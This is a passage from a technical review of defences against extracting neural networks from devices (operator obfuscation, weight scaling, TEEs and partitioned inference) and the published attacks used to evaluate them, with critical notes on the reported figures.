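The second bias stays at 5 because the operator adds it after the larger weight has undone the halving. The paper's lemma gives the general rule for a chain of linear operators, such as convolutions and fully connected operators. DynaMO multiplies the first operator's weights by a, divides the last operator's weights by a, multiplies every bias except the last by a and leaves all other weights unchanged. The paper's explanation of the lemma also divides the last bias by a, which contradicts the lemma and would give 3.5 × 8 + 10 = 38 in the example. Song and colleagues later published a proof of the rule in which the last bias is unchanged.

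#### Capped ReLU

An ordinary ReLU causes no difficulty, because halving a positive input halves the output. A capped ReLU such as ReLU6 does, because it also limits its output to a maximum, β. Zhou and colleagues extended their method to this case with the following rule, which holds for any a between 0 and 1:

ReLUβ( (1/a) × ReLUβ(a × z) ) = ReLUβ(z)

In words, the network scales a value down, applies the cap, scales the result back up and applies the cap again. With a limit of 6 and a = 0.5, the steps are:

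| Original value z | Scaled down | After first cap | Scaled up | After second cap | ReLU6 of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The second cap is needed because scaling up can push a value past the limit, as it does with 8 and 20. The rule fails if a is greater than 1. With a = 2, a value of 4 would become 8, the first cap would cut it to 6, and halving it would give 3 instead of 4.

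As printed, the theorem scales the weights of every operator before the cap, which is correct only when there is one such operator. The version by Song and colleagues scales the first operator's weights and all the biases, and works for a chain of any length.

This extension makes DynaMO usable on ordinary image networks. TensorFlow Lite fuses a convolution with the ReLU that follows it, so DynaMO cannot insert an operator between them to undo the scaling. It inserts the operator after the fused pair instead, where it divides by a and applies the cap again.

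#### Dummy operators that do some work

DynaMO's inserted operators also solve a problem that Zhou and colleagues had exposed in ModelObfuscator. Their attack tool, DLModelExplorer, could find ModelObfuscator's dummy operators because removing them didn't change the network's output. In DynaMO, a dummy can start the scaling or undo it, so the output is wrong without it.

DynaMO chooses pairs of operators at random, and makes as many choices as the network has operators. It draws a new value of *a* each time and may scale the same operator more than once. If an operator sends its output to two others, both have to undo the scaling. Some operators keep their original weights, which Zhou and colleagues consider acceptable because an attacker can't tell which ones they are.

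The disguise leaves a small rounding error. Across the ten test networks, the largest error was on average about 0.00000014 times the largest output.

### DynaMO's results against DLModelExplorer

Zhou and colleagues repeated their attack on the same ten networks, to which they had now added up to 30 dummy operators each:

| Measure | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weight arrays extracted | 98.76% | 52.52% |
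| Operators named correctly | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Operators correctly classified as real or dummy | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Structure similarity | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The classification score overstates the attack's success because DLModelExplorer labelled almost every operator as real, and so was right about the real ones. It correctly identified only 0.5% of dummies on average. That average comes entirely from LeNet, where the scores are consistent with finding one dummy out of 20. It found none in the other nine networks.

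A score obtained this way depends mainly on how many real operators a network has. SSD scored 80.65% and MobileNet 50.82%, although the tool found no dummies in either. The 60.04% also appears to be a misprint for 62.04%, which is both the average of the ten individual scores and the result of subtracting the paper's stated fall of 37.85 points from 99.89%.

The same confusion probably explains most of the fall in the naming rate, which is the share of operators classified as real that the tool named correctly. Under DynaMO, the operators classified as real include the dummies. MobileNet's rate fell from 96.77%, which fits 30 correct names out of 31, to 49.18%, which fits 30 out of 61. The tool therefore seems to have correctly named as many of MobileNet's real operators as before. The results for EfficientNet and the two networks from Android apps fit this pattern too. PoseNet is the clearest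 exception, since its naming rate fell to 26.19%, well below its classification score of 57.89%.

DynaMO thus hid which operators belonged to the original network, but the experiment is weak evidence that it hid what those operators were. The structure similarity adds no further evidence, because it equals the naming rate to two decimal places in each of the ten networks.

The result for weights is stronger. The share of arrays extracted averaged 52.52%, ranging from 25% in LeNet to 68.63% in EfficientNet, and Song and colleagues found nearly the same average, 51.6%, on six other networks. However, the measure counts an array as protected if it differs from the original by 0.0001 or more. This includes scaled arrays, even though they are the right ones for the disguised network. The 52.52% therefore measures how well DynaMO concealed the developer's original weights, not whether a copy of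 the disguised network would work.

The paper also reports that the average extraction error rose from 0.000021 to 0.78. These two averages can't be defined the same way, because the first includes only arrays whose error was below 0.0001.

### What DynaMO costs

In the speed tests by Zhou and colleagues, DynaMO barely slowed the networks down:

| Average over ten networks | Original | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
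|---|---|---|---|
| Time per input on an Intel workstation | 100.9 ms | 103.7 ms | 104.9 ms |
| Time per input on a Xiaomi 11 Pro phone | 73.9 ms | 74.3 ms | 74.8 ms |
| Additional memory while running | 58.4 MB | 72.8 MB | 74.8 MB |

Compared with the original networks, running time rose by 4.0% on the workstation and 1.2% on the phone. Memory use rose by 28.1%, the figure Huang and colleagues give in their review. Most of that increase comes from ModelObfuscator's disguise, which DynaMO applies first. The scaling adds little to memory use because it changes the values of the weights but not their number.

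The speed tests used 20 dummy operators per network, while the security tests used up to 30. The configuration that resisted the attack may therefore be slightly slower than the one timed in the table.

Song and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown. Their six networks took 209 milliseconds on average without protection and 388 with DynaMO, an increase of 86%. ModelObfuscator alone accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. The two studies used different networks and computers, and neither explains the discrepancy, so developers would have to measure the slowdown on their own networks.

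Zhou and colleagues did not test DynaMO against side-channel attacks. They say it may not protect against them, because a disguised network uses the processor and memory in much the same pattern as the original.

### KeyObf: adding a key to the scaling

In 2026, Song and colleagues published KeyObf, which combines ModelObfuscator's random operator names, false sizes and false connections with scaling like DynaMO's. It adds a key that the network needs to undo the scaling.

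If KeyObf multiplies an operator's weights by 0.25, a later operator must multiply by 4 to compensate. KeyObf splits the 4 into two factors, such as 0.2 and 20, and stores only the 0.2 in the network. The 20 comes from an encrypted credential that the developer issues to each authorised user. Without it, the values at that point are 20 times too small and the network gives wrong answers.

The study tested how well KeyObf protects weights from run-time observation, but not how well it protects operators. DLModelExplorer extracted 48.9% of the weights, compared with 51.6% under DynaMO and 97.76% under ModelObfuscator. Song and colleagues do not report how many operators the tool named or how many dummies it found. Their evidence that the random names protect the operators comes from converters and a file parser. These are static tools, and ModelObfuscator had already defeated tools of this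 kind.

The extraction rate was the same with and without the key. The key therefore controls who can use the network, and the scaling provides all the measured protection for the weights. The paper assumes that authorised users may examine the model file out of curiosity but follow the rules. It leaves better protection of the key factors on the user's device to future work.

KeyObf had almost no effect on accuracy, which averaged 71.38% with it and 71.39% without it. The average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds, but the key accounted for only about one millisecond of the increase.

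### NeuroShield: changing the shape of compiled code

DynaMO and KeyObf protect interpreted networks, while NeuroShield, which Zhong and colleagues presented in 2025, protects compiled ones. NeuroShield is the TVM-based compiler mentioned earlier, which merges operators and adds false branches.

The general-purpose obfuscators that had left 98.5% of operator functions recoverable from running networks were much more effective against DnD, a static tool. On three image networks, three of the four obfuscators reduced DnD's success from 100% to zero. Someone who tested only static attacks would have recommended these tools, even though they hardly hinder an attacker who records the program as it runs.

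#### The three techniques

NeuroShield first merges more operators into each function than a compiler normally would, a technique called flexible fusion. TVM normally puts at most one complex operator, such as a convolution, in a function. NeuroShield allows three, or two in transformers because a higher limit slowed the program too much. An observer can no longer treat each function as one operator. NeuroShield does not merge two consecutive operators if the first operator's result is also used elsewhere.

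It then adds fake operators, which run only if a chosen value in an operator's output falls outside the range seen in training. If this range is 1.5 to 2.5, for example, the program can run the real ReLU when the value is in that range, a fake addition when it is lower and a fake convolution when it is higher. With three such choices in a row, a function has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible paths, only one of which is real. The fake operators reuse sections of the network's real weights, so they take up almost no extra storage.

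The third technique reorders the arithmetic. The convolution in the digit classifier described earlier applies each kernel at 576 positions and multiplies 25 pairs of numbers at each. Ordinary code finishes one position before it starts the next. Reordered code calculates the first product for all 576 positions, then the second for all of them, and so on. No result is complete until the last round, so an attacker who wants the full formula for even one result has to record much more.

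#### Results

Zhong and colleagues attacked six protected networks with their extended version of BTD, and the three image networks with DnD as well. The table shows how many functions each attack recovered, with the correct type and attributes:

| Protection | DnD, image networks | Extended BTD, image networks | Extended BTD, language networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
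| Reordering only | 65 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| Fusion only | 4 of 33 | 4 of 33 | 265 of 426 |
| Fusion and fake operators | 0 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 201 of 426 |
| All three | 0 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 201 of 426 |

The last row corresponds to the recovery rates given earlier, 3.03% for image networks and 47.18% for language networks. With reordering, the attack recovered the same functions as without it, but took roughly three to four times as long.

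Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap between image and language networks to how their operators connect. The functions that the attack still recovered either combined the results of several operators, for example by adding them, or stood alone on a shortcut. Such operators are hard to merge with their neighbours, and language networks have more of them. The function counts support this explanation. Fusion reduced the number of functions from 82 to 33 in the image networks, but only from 459 to 425 in the two transformers, ESM and ALBERT.

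The lower fusion limit for transformers may also have contributed. The study did not test both kinds of network with the same limit, so it can't separate the two causes.

These percentages also give every function equal weight, so a merged function with ten operators counts the same as a single addition. An attacker who recovers 47.18% of the functions in the language networks may have learned much less than 47.18% of the design, especially if many of the recovered functions are simple additions. For the image networks, a single function accounts for three percentage points.

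#### Costs and errors

NeuroShield made the networks 7.8% to 36.1% slower. The 36.1% is for ALBERT without reordering, which Zhong and colleagues left out because it more than doubled ALBERT's running time. O-LLVM, a widely used general obfuscator, made the networks take 1.8 to 7.1 times as long, and Tigress, another general obfuscator, made them take at least 190 times as long.

The compiled code grew by 9% to 202%. ESM had the largest increase, but this added little to the model's total size because its code originally took up only about 0.24 megabytes, compared with 30 megabytes of weights. Working memory grew by 3% to 42%.

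NeuroShield can also change a network's answers, because a genuine input may produce a value outside the range seen in training and trigger a fake operator. Test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in five of the six networks, but in ESM, which processes protein sequences, it fell from 89.31% to 85.96%. ESM's training set had only 4,674 examples, too few to show the full range of normal values. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the ranges by about half and measuring them on more varied data, particularly for language networks.

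### FlatD and CustomDLCoder

In *FlatD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried to protect compiled networks, but mainly against attackers who study the code without running it. They had noticed that the softmax functions of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, compiled to almost identical code. This similarity helps attacks that recognise operators by their loop structure.

FlatD breaks each function into blocks and hides the order in which they run. Each block uses a secret value, computed at run time, to calculate which block runs next. The program still performs the same arithmetic in the same order, and the protected networks made the same predictions as the originals on 10,000 images.

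Zhang and colleagues measured how often BTD identified an operator's type correctly:

| Network and compiler setting | No protection | O-LLVM | FlatD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, unoptimised | 100% | 91.67% | 50.00% |
| Digit classifier, optimised | 100% | 92.31% | 38.46% |
| VGG16, unoptimised | 100% | 96.88% | 40.63% |
| VGG16, optimised | 100% | 91.23% | 64.91% |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 61.54%, but only 64.91% is consistent with the same number of functions as the O-LLVM result.) The samples are small, and the percentages for the digit classifier imply just 12 or 13 functions.

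The table measures the step in which BTD reads machine code with a trained classifier, so it shows that FlatD makes code harder to read, but not how FlatD would affect an attack that works out operators from a recording. Zhong and colleagues tested O-LLVM's version of the same technique, and their extended BTD, which does use recordings, still recovered every function. FlatD hides the order of the blocks more thoroughly than O-LLVM, but it may not do much better against recordings because the arithmetic stays the same.

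Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FlatD does not protect connections, attributes or weights. They suggest, but did not build, a version that ties each jump to a check of the program's own code, so that the program would probably crash if an instrumentation tool had altered that code. FlatD is slower than NeuroShield, adding 34% to 180% to the running time, although the two studies used different networks and computers.

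CustomDLCoder instead removes the model file. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) describes how it reads a TensorFlow Lite network, collects the parts of the runtime that the network needs and generates a C++ program containing only those parts. An attacker who unpacks the app no longer finds a separate model file to identify and parse.

Unusually for a defence, CustomDLCoder makes networks faster, because the program doesn't have to interpret a file or prepare for operators it will never use. In tests on 11 networks, including a version of the language model GPT-2, it improved speed by 21.8% on Intel-type processors and 24.3% on Arm processors. Memory use fell by 68.8% on Intel-type processors and 36.0% on Arm.

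But the generated program carries out the same computation as the original. In effect, CustomDLCoder turns an interpreted network into a compiled one. This removes the easiest route for an attacker, but the true values are still in memory while the program runs. Zhou and colleagues also see an advantage in that existing code obfuscators can be applied to the generated program, but later results from Zhong and colleagues on such obfuscators make this less promising.

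### Tests with attacks that were not adapted

A low recovery rate can mean that a defence has removed the information an attacker needs, or that it has broken an assumption built into one attack tool. DLModelExplorer relied on the assumption that a network works equally well without its dummy operators. Zhou and colleagues designed DynaMO's dummies to make that assumption false, so the tool was unlikely to find them. The 0.5% recovery rate confirms that the design works as intended, but it is poor evidence about an attacker who knows how DynaMO works.

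Such an attacker is realistic because the code of DynaMO and NeuroShield is public. Results also depend heavily on the choice of attack. ModelObfuscator defeated every static tool but later failed against run-time observation.

Some studies went further than rerunning an old tool. Zhong and colleagues spent up to five days per network using symbolic execution to try to work out which conditions led to which path. They succeeded for 82 of 87 functions protected by false branches from Fusor, a general obfuscator, but for only one of 34 protected by NeuroShield's. This is good evidence that NeuroShield's false branches resist symbolic execution, although the test covered only four of the six networks and neither transformer.

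Zhong and colleagues' main experiment was less demanding because it fed the networks random numbers, which often triggered the fake operators. They argue that attackers rarely know what genuine inputs look like, since users often prepare the data, and sometimes run the first few operators, before sending it elsewhere for the rest of the computation. This argument fits a network on a remote server better than one that runs entirely on the attacker's own phone. They also argue that splitting a merged function back into its operators is a well-known hard problem, but they did not test an attack designed to do it.

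Song and colleagues tested KeyObf's key by simulating an attacker who had bypassed the authorisation check and was searching for the missing factors. With ten factors, the search restored at least 90% of the network's accuracy in all three trials. With 44 or more, it never succeeded within the limit of 2,000 attempts. The test showed that one factor per scaled operator is too few. No comparable test exists for the scaling meant to protect KeyObf's weights.

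*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) applies a more demanding test to language model systems that disguise weights outside a trusted execution environment and change the disguise every few rounds. It assumes that the device's owner records every version and combines these records with public knowledge about the original model. A defence that passes such a test has withstood an attacker who understands it and has time to collect evidence.

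Huang and colleagues doubt that better disguises alone can solve the problem. They argue that any disguised network must still compute the original function, which exposes information an attacker could use to recover the structure or weights. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its strength depends on what the developer wants to protect. In the example above, the disguised network must produce 33 but doesn't have to produce the original 7.

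## Defences that restrict what can be observed

DynaMO and NeuroShield let the device's owner watch the network run but try to make the recording less useful. Other defences try to stop the owner from watching. An app can check for instrumentation and stop running if it finds any, or the device can run some or all of the network inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Tamper checks

A tamper check is code in an app that looks for signs of observation or interference. Some checks look for an attached debugger, others for a hooking tool or changes to the app's code. Root detection checks whether the phone's owner has taken full control of the operating system, which manufacturers normally prevent. *Anti-Reversing Defenses on Android*, a chapter from an older edition of a widely used guide to testing mobile apps, also treats detecting custom versions of Android as root detection.

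A check can detect only the signs it was written to look for. It relies on the operating system to report the device's state correctly, but an attacker who owns the device may control the operating system. The attacker also has a copy of the check. The guide describes root detection as "not highly effective on its own" and suggests placing several checks throughout the app.

Root detection also flags many people who are not attackers. Guardsquare (2025), which sells app protection, says that most rooted phones show no other sign of compromise and that attackers increasingly use unrooted phones. Guardsquare has a commercial reason to argue that customers need more than root detection, but the testing guide supports the general point.

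Much of the published material on tamper checks comes from such vendors. Academic studies include *ARAP* (2024), which examined how code in Android apps resists run-time analysis, and *SoK: Hardening Techniques in the Mobile Ecosystem* (Steinböck, Troost and colleagues, 2025), which covers Android and iOS. The number of apps that contain checks is a poor measure of protection, because static analysis can miss disguised checks and a check for one kind of tampering does nothing against another.

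For apps that contain neural networks, the independent evidence on tamper checks is indirect. Some of the ten apps in Nayan and colleagues' failed replication did not allow instrumentation, but the researchers did not report how many. Ren and colleagues reused the networks in 83% of their apps, so tamper checks stopped them in at most 17%. But they had already excluded apps that crashed, some of which may have done so because a check worked. Neither study measured how long a check delays a skilled attacker, which is probably what a developer most wants to know.

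### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets the developer's server, rather than the app, decide whether to trust a device. As the device starts, it computes a fingerprint of each important program before running it. It then signs a report of these fingerprints with a key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer's hardware, and the server checks the report against the versions it accepts. Simpler services give the developer a general judgement of the device. SafetyNet, which Google has since replaced with Play Integrity, did this by profiling a phone's software and hardware.

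A valid attestation report shows that a genuine device started approved software, but not that the software is free of faults or that nobody has connected a probe to the hardware. The server also has to trust the manufacturer's keys and every program that helped to produce the report.

Attestation protects a network only if the developer withholds something until the device passes. If the app already contains a readable model, the device's owner has a copy whatever the server decides. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the model off the device at first. Its protected environment starts only if the platform is genuine, the model's provider has signed the environment's software, and the device is locked, meaning it accepts only approved operating systems. The provider checks the environment's attestation key and then sends the model over an encrypted connection. The device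 stores the model in a form that only the same environment can decrypt, so it doesn't need to download the model again. Someone who unlocks the device to install another operating system can no longer use the model.

### Running the whole network inside a TEE

If the whole network runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), software outside it can observe only the input and output. This hides the operators' types, attributes, connections and weights, so the developer doesn't have to disguise any of them.

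The main obstacle is that phone TEEs were designed for small tasks such as managing keys. The usual one, Arm's TrustZone, divides the device's resources between a normal part and a secure part. According to Moon and colleagues, the secure part typically has 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and no access to accelerators. At four bytes each, the digit classifier's weights would need about 47 kilobytes, while VGG16's 138 million weights would need about 550 megabytes. *TensorShield* (2025) describes an earlier system, Occlumency, that ran whole networks in a TEE by loading weights as needed and dividing convolutions into pieces, but loading weights this way adds delay.

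Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites up to 50 times for language models, while *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports 112 times. Both papers propose alternatives to full execution. The slowdown depends on the model and on how well the researchers optimised the version they compared against.

Better software can reduce these overheads. Keeping a language model's weights permanently in the TEE makes answers faster but leaves less memory for everything else. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this trade-off by fetching and decrypting the weights for later steps while the device computes earlier ones. It also puts a minimal driver for the accelerator inside the TEE and leaves the rest of the driver outside.

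Newer hardware may also help. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines and does not need TrustZone's fixed division of memory, but Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no hardware with CCA was available. Samsung Research (2026) still lists slow model loading and a restriction to small, quantised models among the obstacles to protected AI on devices. Some TEEs include a graphics chip, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes mature support as largely confined to Nvidia's recent server hardware.

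A TEE also doesn't remove side channels. Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that isolation makes attacks harder but that many studies have found ways around it. Most of the designs described here exclude side channels from their threat models.

### ASGARD's protected virtual machine

ASGARD avoids TrustZone's limits by running the network in a protected virtual machine with its own operating system and memory. A small trusted program, the hypervisor, prevents the phone's main operating system from accessing that memory. The hypervisor also gives the virtual machine direct access to the accelerator, blocks other devices from reading the virtual machine's memory, and resets the accelerator before anything else can use it. The manufacturer's existing accelerator software runs unchanged.

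Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on a Rockchip processor with an accelerator. The largest remaining cost came from operators that the accelerator does not support. Each time it reaches one, it interrupts the main processor, and handling the interrupt means leaving the protected virtual machine and entering it again. The researchers reduced these exits by grouping unsupported operators that did not depend on one another. They compared the running times with those of unprotected networks:

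| Network | Exits, original order | Exits, grouped | Extra time, original order | Extra time, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | No change |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | No change |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

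The negative figure does not mean that protection makes a network faster, because the unprotected version apparently kept its original order and grouping might have sped it up as well. Both Lite Transformer networks finish within a few milliseconds, so even a short delay is a large percentage of their running time.

In a separate test that included assigning the accelerator to the virtual machine, ASGARD added 2.01% to MobileNetV1's running time, excluding the time to transfer the input and output.

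ASGARD hides the network's structure less completely than its weights. The main operating system receives the accelerator's interrupts first, so an observer can learn that the accelerator has reached an unsupported operator. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the time between interrupts might reveal which operators ran in between. They did not measure how much of a network's structure an observer could infer from this timing.

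ASGARD also assumes an attacker who uses only software, which excludes an owner who attaches probes to the memory or the accelerator. The provider must trust the hypervisor, the device's firmware and everything in TrustZone's secure world. ASGARD's main new component adds about 2,000 lines of code to the hypervisor's original 12,000. Moving the design to another chip requires new code for controlling memory access and resetting the accelerator. The researchers worked out what this would involve on Google's Pixel 6, but they took measurements only on the Rockchip processor.

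### Splitting the network

Partitioned designs run part of the network in a TEE and the rest on ordinary hardware. Early versions protected only selected operators. DarkneTZ, for example, shielded the last part of a network and left the earlier part readable. Newer designs run light operations, such as normalisation and softmax, in the TEE and send the heavy matrix multiplications to the GPU with disguised weights.

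For example, suppose the input is 2 and the secret weight is 5, so the correct product is 10. The TEE disguises the weight by adding a secret 7 and gives the graphics chip the result, 12. The chip returns 2 × 12 = 24. The TEE then subtracts 2 × 7 = 14 to get 10, without giving the chip the original weight.

With real matrices, this subtraction can take as much work as the original multiplication. Multiplying a row of 768 numbers by a 768 × 768 matrix takes 589,824 multiplications. If the TEE adds an independent random number to every weight, it needs another 589,824 to remove their effect, so computing the product itself would take no more work. Designers therefore use disguises with a regular pattern. The TEE can reorder the columns, multiply each column by its own number, change a few individual weights, or add a mask built from a small number of columns. Removing a mask built from one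 column takes 1,536 multiplications.

The regularity that makes a disguise quick to compute can also help an attacker remove it. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe a choice between schemes with security guarantees, which slow inference because they use the TEE so often, and fast schemes that are insecure. Preparing random masks in advance also saves time, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies weaknesses in that approach.

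### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

ArrowMatch, the attack by Wang, Dong and colleagues, compares disguised weights, one column at a time, with those of the public model that the developer fine-tuned. Each column can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which is twice as long but points the same way. Reordering columns doesn't change their directions either, and fine-tuning changes them only slightly. A disguised column therefore still points in nearly the same direction as its counterpart in the public model.

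In tests on five disguise schemes with four models and seven datasets, ArrowMatch matched columns with over 98% accuracy. The copies it produced performed 1.67 times as well as copies made without the disguised weights. An attacker with unprotected weights reached 1.70 times, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak in response. It adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column, which changes the columns' directions, and then reorders the result. It protected against ArrowMatch almost as well as running the whole model in a TEE, and was 2.83 times as fast on a machine with SGX, Intel's TEE.

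The researchers also argued that undoing ArrowCloak would amount to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues showed that this argument fails. A proof would have to show that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but the ArrowCloak paper only rewrote its own equations to resemble that problem. The numbers ArrowCloak uses also don't follow the distributions that Learning with Errors requires.

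Liu, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof does not make a scheme breakable, but they also found a practical weakness. All the columns share the same secret component, which leaves a pattern across the matrix even though each column looks unfamiliar on its own. Their attack recovered at least 99.92% of the column matches in six tests. The reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

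They also tested masks built from more columns, on a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative. With 64 columns, the reconstructed network agreed with the original on 95.53% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, about what guessing between two answers would give. The larger mask prevented a working copy in this test, although the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. But with a 512-column mask and a 768 × 768 matrix, sending the multiplication to the graphics chip no longer saves the TEE any arithmetic. Removing the mask takes 786,432 multiplications per row of input, more than the 589,824 needed to compute the product inside the TEE.

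### The September 2026 study

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* examines whether these failures have a common cause. The researchers analysed seven published schemes and found that all draw on the same four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, changing a few weights and adding a mask built from a small number of columns. Six schemes use only one operation, and ArrowCloak combines three. The researchers proved that any efficient combination of the four can be written in one standard form, then developed an attack on that form, called Collapse.

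The researchers used four models, the largest with 1.54 billion weights, in ten combinations of model and task. The attacker knew the public model that the developer had started from and could collect answers from the protected model amounting to less than 1% of the original training data. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacker's copies:

| Protection | Disguise | Average accuracy of the copy |
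|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91.11% |
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Adds a mask | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scales | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reorders | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Scales, reorders and adds a mask | 90.33% |
| Standard form | All four | 89.97% |
| Attacker ignores the disguised weights | Not applicable | 62.51% |

No scheme lowered the average by more than 1.2 percentage points. The researchers ran each combination only once, but the results are so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain them. They tested the published weight transformations rather than each complete system. All the tasks were classification, so the study does not show how good a copied chatbot would be.

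LoRO's measured protection depends heavily on the attack used. Xiong and colleagues had reported that model stealing scored only 0.94 against LoRO, compared with at least 3.37 against earlier schemes. But Collapse worked as well against LoRO as against the others.

Changing a model's disguise frequently may help the attacker. Designers do it so that an attacker cannot build up knowledge of a single version. But the weights stay the same, so each new version gives the attacker another view of them, and Collapse works by comparing these views.

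The researchers also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes columns with other columns and rows with other rows. It took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. Across nine combinations, Collapse's copies averaged 62.23%, against 62.40% for an attacker who ignored the disguised weights. Collapse still helped the attacker in some combinations. On one task, its copy of a Qwen model reached 66.94%, compared with 51.17% without the disguised weights. An attacker who used the better method for each combination would average 65.6%, still far below 90%. The researchers did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general.

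### What the partitioned designs leave visible

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* assumes that attackers can identify the public model with existing fingerprinting methods, and so know its architecture. Wang, Dong and colleagues make the same assumption. Neither study tests how well a partitioned design would hide an unfamiliar architecture.

Designs that keep the light operators inside the TEE and send disguised weight matrices to the graphics chip would probably hide the operator structure poorly. The chip needs the dimensions of every matrix it multiplies, and an observer can record the order of the multiplications. BERT-Base, one of the test models, has 12 blocks with six weight matrices each, and disguising the numbers in these 72 matrices doesn't change their sizes. The observer doesn't see the light operators directly, but their position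 between known multiplications limits what they could be. This exposure matters mainly to a developer who has invented a new architecture.

### Protection, cost and supported devices

| Approach | Types, attributes and connections | Weights | Reported running time, compared with no protection | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper checks | Hidden only if the app stops before running the network | Same | No measurements for neural networks | Ordinary phones |
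| Whole network in a TEE without an accelerator | Hidden, apart from side channels | Hidden, apart from side channels | Up to 50 times (Wang, Dong and colleagues) or 112 times (Xiong and colleagues) | Devices whose TEE has room for the network |
| ASGARD | Hidden from software, apart from clues in interrupts | Hidden from software | 0.99 to 1.06 times | Tested on one Rockchip processor |
| Partitioned, with disguised weights | Matrix sizes and order visible | Recovered from the lightweight schemes that Collapse attacked | 1.49 times for LoRO, about 4.4 times for ShadowNet | Devices with a TEE and a separate processor for the heavy work |

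Most of these times come from different networks and machines, so they give only a rough ranking, but Moon and colleagues ran MobileNetV1 with both ASGARD and ShadowNet on the same processor. ShadowNet, a partitioned design that they simulated, took 4.33 times as long as ASGARD. Without ShadowNet's disguise, the ratio fell to 1.43, so most of the extra time went on disguising and restoring data.

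The partitioned designs also depend on hardware that differs from a phone's. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured ArrowCloak on SGX, which Intel has removed from its newer desktop and laptop processors. The September 2026 study's prototype took 923 milliseconds to run one block of BERT-Base with ArrowCloak. The graphics chip was computing for only about six milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent transferring data and restoring results inside the TEE. The prototype was written in Python and an optimised version would be faster, but a faster graphics chip would make little difference.
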